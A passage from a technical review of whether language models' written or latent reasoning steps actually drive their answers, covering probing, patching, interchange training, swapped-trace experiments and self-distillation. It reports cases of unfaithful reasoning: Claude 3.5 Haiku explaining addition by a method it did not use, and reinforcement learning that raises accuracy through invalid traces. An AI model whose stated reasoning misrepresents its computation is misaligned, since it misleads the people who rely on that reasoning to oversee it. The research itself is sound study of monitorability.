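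The experiment doesn't fully isolate information that is stored but unused. A probe that Chen and colleagues trained on the states of all their models recovered the steps less well from this model than from those with gradual replacement. The states may therefore have stored the steps poorly as well as having little effect on the answer. Patching could have separated these explanations, but the study relies on probes, gradients and accuracy.

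The form of the target also mattered. Instead of reconstruction, Chen and colleagues tried pulling each latent state toward the average of the word vectors in its step. This lowered the accuracy of gradual replacement from 31.2% to 23.2%. They attribute the drop partly to information lost in averaging. But a model that received the true averages as input reached 41.2%, close to the result with written steps, so most of the drop probably came from the model's difficulty in producing the averages.

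### A step that is readable but has no effect

A mechanistic study of one latent method, CODI, gives more direct evidence on whether models use the steps they represent. CODI trains a single network as both a teacher, which writes out the steps, and a student, which passes through a fixed number of latent states and then answers. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states just before the answer toward the teacher's.

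Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied CODI to small transformers and a task with known intermediate results. Each problem is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, and the model has to update a state with each one:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the list 7, 4, 3, the intermediate result s₂ is 29. The next step gives 29 · 3 + 1 = 88, and subtracting 50 leaves the answer, 38.

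With three numbers in the list, s₂ was readable at all six latent positions. Liang and Pan then ran the model on problems with a changed second number and restored one hidden state at a time from the correct run. Restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent sequence brought accuracy back to 100%. The first latent state restored about 80% and the second about 70%, but the later ones restored nothing.

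This result alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the later states, because several positions may hold copies of s₂. A second experiment suggests that the third and fourth states hold such copies. Of the positions that might supply s₂, Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one at a time, and any one of the first four latent states was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The fifth and sixth states failed both tests, even though a probe could read s₂ from them.

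Longer problems did not produce longer chains of internal steps. The model formed both intermediate results in problems with four numbers, but with five or more, only the last one or two were readable, even in problems with 31 steps. Changing the number of latent states from one to 20 made no qualitative difference.

Liang and Pan attribute this to the information lost at each step. In arithmetic modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, whatever the previous state was. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge some states, giving them the same result. The answer therefore often depends mainly on the last few numbers, and a model can do well without following the whole chain. With a prime modulus such as 41, where no multiplier merges states, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Liang and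 Pan found the same pattern in a task built from arbitrary functions, where they could control how much information each step lost.

Liang and Pan also removed parts of the training loss on 31-step problems. The late intermediate results still appeared without the loss that matches hidden states. They disappeared only when the teacher's training on written steps was removed too. Because teacher and student share their weights, the written steps seem to have shaped the latent computation more than the hidden-state target did. That target applies only just before the answer and doesn't specify what each latent state should hold.

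### Accuracy can rise as the steps lose influence

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed latent models through training. Their main task, ProsQA, gives a set of statements of the form "Every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. They changed one statement in each of 405 problems so that the other category became correct, and confirmed every change with a search program. They then measured responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that switched to the new correct answer.

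COCONUT, a method that replaces written steps with latent states one at a time, reached 96.5% accuracy with GPT-2 but only 17% responsiveness. A model that wrote its steps had lower accuracy, about 76%, but 73% responsiveness. CODI's responsiveness was 4%, close to the 0.3% of a model trained on answers alone.

COCONUT had been more responsive earlier in training. Between the 11th and 20th passes through the data, its accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, while its responsiveness fell from 70% to 28%. The largest drop in responsiveness came when a third latent state replaced a written step. When Jin and colleagues postponed that replacement by six passes, the drop also came six passes later. Edited text alone didn't confuse the final model, which answered 97% of problems correctly after edits that left the answer unchanged, compared with 21% after edits that changed it.

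The latent states lost influence over the same period. Replacing all of them with random noise changed 14% of answers early in training and none near the end. Jin and colleagues also exchanged latent states between the original and edited versions of a problem, as in activation patching. Whether they exchanged the first two states or all of them, only two of 2,430 answers changed. The full problem text was still in the model's context, so the model could have recovered the information from there.

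This decline does not occur in all latent reasoning. On mathematics problems with two answer options, the share of answers that noise changed fell from 32% to 10%, but it rose from 64% to 87% when the same problems required open-ended numerical answers. Swapping in states from other questions changed 93% of the open-ended answers by the end, so those answers clearly depended on the latent states. But neither intervention shows which steps the states contained.

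Jin and colleagues then tried supervising the latent states. When a latent state replaced the statement "Every A is a B", the model had to predict the first token of B from that state. At the end of training on ProsQA, responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% for a run without these targets, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. This shows that targets for hidden states can change how a model answers, at least for GPT-2 on this task. Responsiveness was still less than half that of the model with written steps. Jin and colleagues also note that a shortcut could produce high responsiveness, so the gain doesn't establish that the answers came from the supervised states.

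### Supervised units that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from supervised states. One network converts an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings". A second network predicts the species from those scores. However, the scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage.

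Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and they trained the concept network without odd-or-even labels. The second network should then have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

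The reason is that the concept scores were probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 both mean "no", but the difference between them can reflect the shape of the digit. The second network learned to use such differences.

Leaked information can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had supervised units for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a positive example above a negative one. A model given only the true values of those two facts can score at most 0.875. When they trained both networks together, the model scored 0.999, because its two units also carried information about the third fact. Adding an unlabeled unit for the third fact didn't stop the leakage, and neither did removing correlations between units.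 Even yes-or-no units can leak when there are enough of them.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the scores. H measures uncertainty, so leakage is the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already has the concepts. In the experiment with the digits, the concepts say nothing about the label, so any accuracy above chance comes from leakage. High accuracy on the concepts themselves doesn't rule it out, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

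The same concern applies to the multiplication model, although Bai and colleagues didn't examine it. Their added loss constrains only one weighted sum of the numbers in a head's output, so the rest of the vector can still carry other information that affects the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is useful because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, which would make a model without leakage inaccurate. Such a model can't reliably identify reptiles, for example, if nobody has labeled scales. He proposes judging models by interventions, in which a person sets the concept units to their correct values and checks whether the answer improves. He also recommends training models to answer correctly under these interventions. His argument for leakage is weaker in arithmetic, where the running sums fully determine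 the answer.

### Putting the causal role into the loss

The targets so far specify what a hidden state should contain, and interchange intervention training also specifies how that state should affect the model's output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which turns the patching test into a training objective.

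The method starts with a causal model, a simple program with named intermediate variables, and an assignment of each variable to certain hidden states in the network. Each training update then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Replace the chosen hidden state in the base run with the one from the source run.
3. Make the same replacement in the program and note its output.
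4. Train the network to give that output.

In symbols, the loss is

Σ over b, s of ℓ( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where b and s are the base and source, C is the program, N the network, V the variable and Π(V) the hidden states assigned to it. IntInv stands for the output after the replacement, and ℓ measures the difference between the two outputs.

Suppose V is the first partial product, the base is 12 × 34, and the source is 12 × 55, as in the patching test in the first section. The network would then have to answer 420. The reciting model would still answer 408 and incur a loss, even though it answers every ordinary problem correctly.

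Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. It has one hidden unit for each input and outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1. It handles all four inputs correctly. For the input (true, false), the first unit is 0.45, and for (false, true), the second unit is 0.50. Replacing the second unit's value in the first case with the 0.50 from the second case should make the network output "true", since each unit then stands for a true input. But the two values add up to only 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Replacements of this kind gave the right output in 81% of cases. A single training update raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's answers when no values were replaced.

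If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network provably responds to these replacements exactly as the program does. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, so Geiger and colleagues report interchange accuracy, the share of replacements after which the network and the program give the same output.

Their first large test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit indicated which of the other three the network should name. The test set put certain digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. One of the networks they compared had direct hidden-state targets, which meant that a linear classifier had to be able to read each digit from the states assigned to it.

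| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Answers and hidden-state targets | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Answers and extra images with exchanged digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and hidden-state targets | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
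| Interchange training without exchanges between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Direct targets for the hidden states made no difference to test accuracy. They also hardly changed the causal role of those states on the training data, where interchange accuracy was 89.4% with the targets and 88.8% without them. Interchange training raised interchange accuracy to 99.0%.

The last row complicates the comparison on test data. In the full method, Geiger and colleagues also moved states between positions, for instance from the top left to the bottom right, so the network trained on digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Without these exchanges, interchange accuracy on the training data was still 99.5%, but the network failed on the test set. A state can therefore play the intended causal role on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Exchanging parts of the images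 themselves worked nearly as well as the full method, so much of the gain in test accuracy probably came from the new combinations of digits and positions.

The methods ranked similarly, but with less contrast, on a navigation task where a network had to turn commands about colored shapes into a sequence of movements. On commands with new combinations involving size, answer-only training produced 42% correct sequences, hidden-state targets 39%, interchange training 66%, and hidden-state targets with interchange training 75%. When the target was in a new direction, the combined method reached only 15%, but answer-only training and hidden-state targets alone produced no correct sequences. For new combinations involving color, however, hidden-state targets alone raised accuracy from 56% to 77%.

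The sentence-comparison task that Geiger's group had used in the first section's patching study most clearly separated behavior from mechanism. BERT trained on additional sentence pairs, made by exchanging phrases, answered almost perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the researchers assigned the intermediate variable to a suitable layer. Only the network with interchange training used the supervised state as the program prescribed.

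The method takes extra computation because each update has to process a source input as well as a base input. Someone also has to write the program and decide which hidden states should hold its variables, and that decision affects the result. In BERT, the earliest layers gave lower accuracy than layer 6 and above. In the image network, layers near the output didn't work, and each digit's states had to lie directly above its part of the image. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different assignments of variables to hidden states can produce different results.

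Even a loss of zero would not determine the whole internal process, because the network, like the student in knowledge transfer, could still compute 48 by a shortcut. A more detailed program, with variables for the steps that lead to 48, would extend the guarantee to those steps. That is feasible for arithmetic, where the whole procedure is known, but few tasks people give language models come with such a program.

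## Imitating written steps: when the text and the answer come apart

Most language models learn steps by imitating the text of worked solutions, with no target for their hidden states. The imitation loss from the first section then splits into a part for the trace and a part for the answer. With *x* as the problem, *z* as the trace and *a* as the answer, it is

L = −Σ log p(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁) − Σ log p(*a*ⱼ | *x*, *z*, *a*₁, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁)

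The sum over *z* is small if the model writes the expected steps, and the sum over *a* is small if it gives the right answer after those steps. The model can get that answer from the steps, from the problem, or from both. The steps take part in computing the answer only if the answer depends on what the model wrote, so that different text in the trace would have led to a different answer.

Training on the trace can also affect the answer indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Learning to write partial products may build features that help with multiplication, even if the model never uses the written products to compute its answer.

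Researchers can test how much the content of the steps matters by training a model on steps from other problems. If they swap traces at random between problems, a trace contains no information about the answer that follows it, so p(*a* | *x*, *z*) = p(*a* | *x*). The loss is then lowest for a model that ignores the trace's content. If a model trained this way still does better than one trained on answers alone, the improvement can't come from following the steps.

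### Search traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran this test with mazes on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Their correct traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell *n* a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds the neighboring cells to the list, until it reaches the goal. The trace records every operation with its coordinates and costs. A program can therefore replay a model's trace and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall. It also rejects a trace if the search leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer. Any legal path to the goal counts as a correct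 answer, even a roundabout one.

The models were transformers with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on mazes without loops and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives the share of test mazes that each model solved and, in parentheses, the share of those solutions that came with a valid trace.

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
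|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, answers only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% (97.7%) | 54.0% (92.0%) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% (0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 11.7% (0%) | 0.2% (0%) |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% (89.0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) | 62.1% (85.2%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% (0%) | 29.0% (0%) | 95.4% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |

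The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote a search through some other maze, usually starting from the wrong cell or running into a wall, and then gave a correct path through the maze they were given. They mostly matched or beat the models trained on correct traces, and in the random-wall group they did much better on caves and random walls. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting weights gave the same ranking.

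Training on correct traces produced models whose text and answer usually agreed, at least on familiar mazes. But in 8% of its responses across all the test mazes, the model trained on loop-free mazes wrote a search with no illegal steps and then gave a path that the search had not found, so the answer clearly did not follow from the written steps.

Traces and answers also agreed less often on longer problems. In another experiment, a model trained on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of its solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16%, and only 52% of those solutions had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. Some decline is unavoidable because longer traces have more room for error, but if errors had occurred at the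 same rate per operation as in the training range, roughly 78% of the longer traces would still have been valid. In a related test, a model trained on loop-free mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with start and goal in open space, which A\* handles easily.

### Why an irrelevant search might help

Two things might explain the large gap between swapped traces and no traces (83% against 10%). Swapped traces give the network thousands of extra positions at which to compute before it answers. They also come from real mazes, so learning to write them may teach the network which cells are neighbors and how such mazes are built. Training with meaningless filler in place of the traces would help separate these two explanations.

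Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize consistency. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy fell as the swapped share grew, then recovered as it approached 100%. This fits the analysis of the loss, since a model trained on mixed data can't tell in advance whether to rely on a trace, while one trained only on swapped traces can safely ignore their content. Other work also suggests that regular traces are easier to learn from. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), models learned to find shortest paths best from long traces with systematic backtracking and worst from traces that mixed two orders of exploration.

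The benefit of swapped traces over answers alone disappeared in a larger model that had already learned from general text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. Trained on answers alone, it solved 99.7% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 98.0% when trained on swapped traces. Correct traces helped considerably on mazes with long corridors, one unfamiliar kind, where the model solved 99% with correct traces, 78% with answers alone and 77% with swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but that holds only in comparison with the original Qwen3-8B, which solved about 1%.

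### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning to see whether training that improves the answers also corrects the traces. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

For the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and the share of its solutions with valid traces stayed at 97% to 98%. For the random-wall model, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. As a share of all responses, correct paths with valid traces fell from 46% to 39%, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came in responses with invalid traces. The swapped-trace models also improved, to 99.5% and 98.5% on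 their own kinds of maze, without ever writing a valid trace.

### School mathematics with checkable steps

A maze search is an unusual kind of reasoning, so it matters whether the same holds for ordinary derivations. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created a synthetic version of school mathematics, called iGSM, in which a program can check each step. A typical problem states that each manatee has 18 of a certain organ, that a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that number, and that each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the solution runs as follows:

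- Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- Salivary glands per manatee: 21
- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

This counts as five operations, including the opening statement of the 18. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which the solution doesn't need.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces, which were valid, taken from other problems, partly scrambled, or absent. To scramble a trace, they mixed the tokens of its opening sentences into one unreadable block and left the later sentences intact. Because the block always ended at the end of a sentence, scrambling "10%" of the sentences affected about 21% of the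 tokens.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero makes every product that depends on it zero. The swapped-trace model therefore learned almost nothing useful about long problems. Its 82% in the first column comes from the short problems that make up most of that test. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Unlike in the maze experiments, it also did worse than the model trained without traces.

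Scrambling the first 10% didn't measurably lower accuracy, even though none of that model's traces passed the check. Its small lead at 23 operations is noise, since two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points there. At 30%, the model still scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, three times the score of the model without traces. An invalid trace can evidently still help a model reach the right answer. In one example, the readable part of the trace began by using the value 13 from the scrambled block and later used 22, and both values were correct for their quantities. In another, the model took a wrong value from the block, calculated correctly from there and reached a wrong answer. In both examples, the model seems to have used the block as a scratch pad that people can't read, though Puduppully and colleagues didn't edit the blocks to confirm this.

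### Correct answers with invalid traces

The model trained only on valid traces also produced invalid ones. Of its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations would have looked fine to a reader who checked only the form and the arithmetic. To find the mistake, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, the reader would have had to compare the trace with the problem.

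In most of these cases, the answer may well have followed from the written steps, mistake included, so they don't prove that the model found it by some other route. Of the 377 traces at 23 operations that looked fine but used a wrong quantity, 234 gave the right value anyway, for instance because both quantities were 0. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error.

On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 94% of answers with valid traces were correct, compared with 32% of those with invalid traces (calculated from the paper's counts). Validity and correctness were still closely related, but a correct answer had become much weaker evidence of a valid trace.

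### Why swapped traces work in mazes and fail in long calculations

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results on the two tasks may differ because the content of a trace matters only when the calculation is too long for a single forward pass. The unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, while harder school problems need more steps in sequence. The paper's experiments don't test this explanation directly.

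The explanation fits the theory in the first section. A swapped trace adds positions, and so more parallel computation, but it doesn't carry the problem's intermediate results from one pass to the next. The network therefore has to complete the whole chain within its 12 layers, a limit that valid traces remove. Results without traces decline as expected, from 98% at five operations to 58% at ten and 25% at 15.

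Mazes may be less demanding in this respect. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that transformers trained on mazes use the hidden state of a single token to represent which cells connect. If a network can represent the layout this way, it has less to gain from writing out a search. The form of the answer may also matter. A path is a long list of moves, and each move the model writes becomes input for the next. So even a model with an irrelevant trace can work through the maze step by step in the answer itself, whereas the answer to a school problem is one number. Both points are inferences from separate experiments.

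This account predicts that swapped-trace models will also fail in mazes if the route requires a long enough chain of dependent decisions. It doesn't explain why the small maze model did so badly with answers alone. Qwen3-8B needed no traces, and the small model solved most mazes with irrelevant ones, so the difficulty was probably in learning the task rather than in doing it.

### Incorrect steps in question answering

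Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried a similar intervention on models already trained on general text. In one of their datasets, the model reads a list of dated facts about a person and answers a question such as which employer the person had while also working at a certain university. The trace first states the relation between the dates, such as "during" or "overlap", and then quotes the relevant fact. For the incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues chose a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

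| Task and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web search questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web search questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short reasoning puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
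| Short reasoning puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on correct traces did better than models trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. The correct-trace models did better than models trained on answers alone in only two, one of them by a fraction of a point. The table supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct steps don't reliably improve answers. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the content of the steps makes no difference, because incorrect steps lowered the larger Llama model's score by about 3 points and the smaller one's by 8 points on the puzzles.

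The measure of trace quality is also open to doubt. On the web search questions, models trained on incorrect traces quoted the right passage more often than models trained on correct ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen). Either the incorrect traces were less misleading than Bhambri and colleagues intended, or the scoring was too lenient.

These tasks need little sequential computation. The answer is often a phrase in one of the given facts, and a model that finds that fact directly doesn't need the written classification. If the explanation for the mazes is right, the answer should be least likely to depend on the written text in tasks like these.

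Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Training on these long, meandering traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models they compared. But participants in a 100-person study rated these traces the hardest to follow. They scored the R1 traces 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, and the short rule-based traces 4.9. Models trained on the rule-based traces were the least accurate. Selecting training text for accuracy alone can therefore produce traces that people find harder to oversee.

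### Whether the model plans before it writes

Ye and colleagues had drawn a much more positive conclusion from the same school mathematics. They argue that models trained on these solutions learn to reason, and even to plan. Their training solutions contain only the steps that the question requires and don't show how those steps were chosen. Yet the model learned to write solutions with almost no unnecessary steps, so Ye and colleagues infer that it identifies the necessary quantities before it starts to write.

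They supported this with probes for six properties, including whether a quantity is necessary for the answer, whether the model has already computed it, and whether it could be computed next. After the problem and question but before the model wrote its first step, a probe could distinguish necessary from unnecessary quantities with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Probes could also detect which quantities depend on which others before the question appeared. The same probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so the information came from training.

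The probe detected some of the model's mistakes before the model wrote them. When Ye and colleagues kept the text of problems based on 15 operations but asked about a different quantity, the model computed 332 unnecessary quantities, and the probe had already classified 68% of them as necessary. A 16-layer network also outperformed a 4-layer one of twice the size, and quantities further from the question became readable only in deeper layers. If Ye and colleagues are right, imitating written steps changed the internal process by creating a calculation that the text never mentions.

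This evidence is limited, partly because of how the probes work. To test for a quantity, Ye and colleagues add its name to the end of the text and run the model on it, so the model can work out whether the quantity is necessary while it processes the name. High accuracy shows that the model can do this when given the name, but not that it had already listed the necessary quantities. The link between the probe's errors and the model's errors is more persuasive, but it is only a correlation. Patching would be a stronger test. If the model uses the state that marks a quantity as necessary to choose its steps, changing that state should make it add or omit the corresponding step.

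Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the sentences all follow one template and that the harder test problems differ from the training problems only in length. Davis still accepts the result about short solutions and argues that it implies planning, because a model could not reliably leave out unnecessary steps without first working out the solution.

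Puduppully and colleagues question that inference. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in the chain, the one on which nothing else depends. A model that always computes toward the end of the chain would therefore appear to select steps to suit the question. Many problems also give the model little to leave out, since half of those with 20 operations contain no unnecessary quantities. The short solutions also depended on the training text. When Puduppully and colleagues trained on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the model's solutions at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

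They then changed the question's target to another quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. Among correctly answered problems based on 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were part of the calculation for the original target, so the model had some tendency to follow the old chain.

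Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the solutions are short because of how the questions are posed. Their results suggest a more moderate reading. Even after the question was moved, more than 90% of the correct solutions contained no unnecessary steps, which would be impossible if the model always followed the chain to its end. The model apparently chooses steps based on the question most of the time, with a bias from training. That is compatible with planning, but we can't tell from the written solutions whether the model plans everything in advance or decides at each step what to compute next.

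### A description of addition that doesn't match the computation

A study of a commercial language model shows a simpler case in which the text does not match the internal process. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its outputs. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognizable properties of the input, and traced how these features influence one another.

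The model added 36 and 59 using parallel pathways. One estimated the sum, while another determined the last digit from something like a memorized table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favors answers ending in 5. Together, an estimate in the nineties and a final 5 give 95. This is much like the shortcut the reciting model used in the first section.

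When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns the two skills. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, while training on the answers shapes the circuits that add. The imitation loss doesn't require the explanation to match what those circuits do.

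The explanation in this example came after the answer. A model could use steps written before the answer to reach it, so the example doesn't show that those steps would be equally irrelevant.

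## Self-distillation: a teacher that has seen the solution

In the imitation experiments, the student learned from traces it hadn't written. On-policy self-distillation instead trains the student on its own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means. The worked solution appears only in the prompt of a second copy of the same model, which corrects each attempt token by token.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed the method for mathematical reasoning. They expect explaining a given solution to be easier than finding one, so a model that has read the solution should be able to teach the same model when it hasn't.

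### One training step

1. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
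4. It updates the student's weights to bring the two closer, treating the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

For a problem *x*, a solution *z* and an attempt with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_N, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁) )

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), is zero when the two distributions match. With the teacher's distribution first, it is known as forward KL.

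Suppose the student has written "12 × 4 =" and gives 48 a probability of 60% and 46 a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives 48 a probability of 95%. The update raises the student's probability for 48. If the student writes 46, the teacher scores the rest of an attempt that already contains an error.

Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one vocabulary token can add to the loss, because the teacher's and student's predictions differed far more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones.

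GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the maze experiments, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the answer was right. Self-distillation gives each token its own target and can learn from short attempts, so it needs much less compute. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 updates of each method on the same mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114.

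Unlike generalized distillation, this method provides probabilities for the steps as well as the answer, though its loss still depends only on the network's outputs.

### π-Distill: learning from traces the teacher writes

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduces π-Distill for cases where a company hides its strongest model's reasoning and shows only the model's actions, such as calls to a booking tool. The teacher gets a record of successful actions as its privileged information. One network is again both teacher and student, but here the teacher writes the traces, including new reasoning to go with the actions.

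The method maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives, α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student:

J_teacher = E[R] − β KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

J_student = E[(p_S / p_T) R] − β KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Both averages are over traces from the teacher, R is the reward for completing the task, and p_T and p_S are now probabilities of whole traces. The first objective trains the teacher to earn rewards while keeping its traces close to what the student would write. The second trains the student to reproduce successful traces, weighted by how likely the student is to write them. Penaloza and colleagues train the teacher too because they found that smaller models often can't make good use of privileged information at first.

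On customer-service and travel-planning tasks, π-Distill outperformed the standard recipe of imitating a stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. This shows that a student can learn to act well without the expert's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning the student learns to write is sound, because the teacher has a list of successful actions before it starts. The teacher's text may justify an action without including the considerations that would lead someone to choose it.

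### The student learns an average

The student can't see the solution, and this limits what it can learn. Let *s* be everything the student has at some position, meaning the problem and the attempt so far. Several solutions *z* may be compatible with *s*, with probabilities P(*z* | *s*). Write p_z for the teacher's next-token distribution when it has solution *z*, and p̄ for the average of these distributions, p̄ = Σ P(*z* | *s*) p_z. For any student distribution q, the expected loss at that position splits into two parts:

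Σ P(*z* | *s*) KL(p_z ‖ q) = Σ P(*z* | *s*) KL(p_z ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

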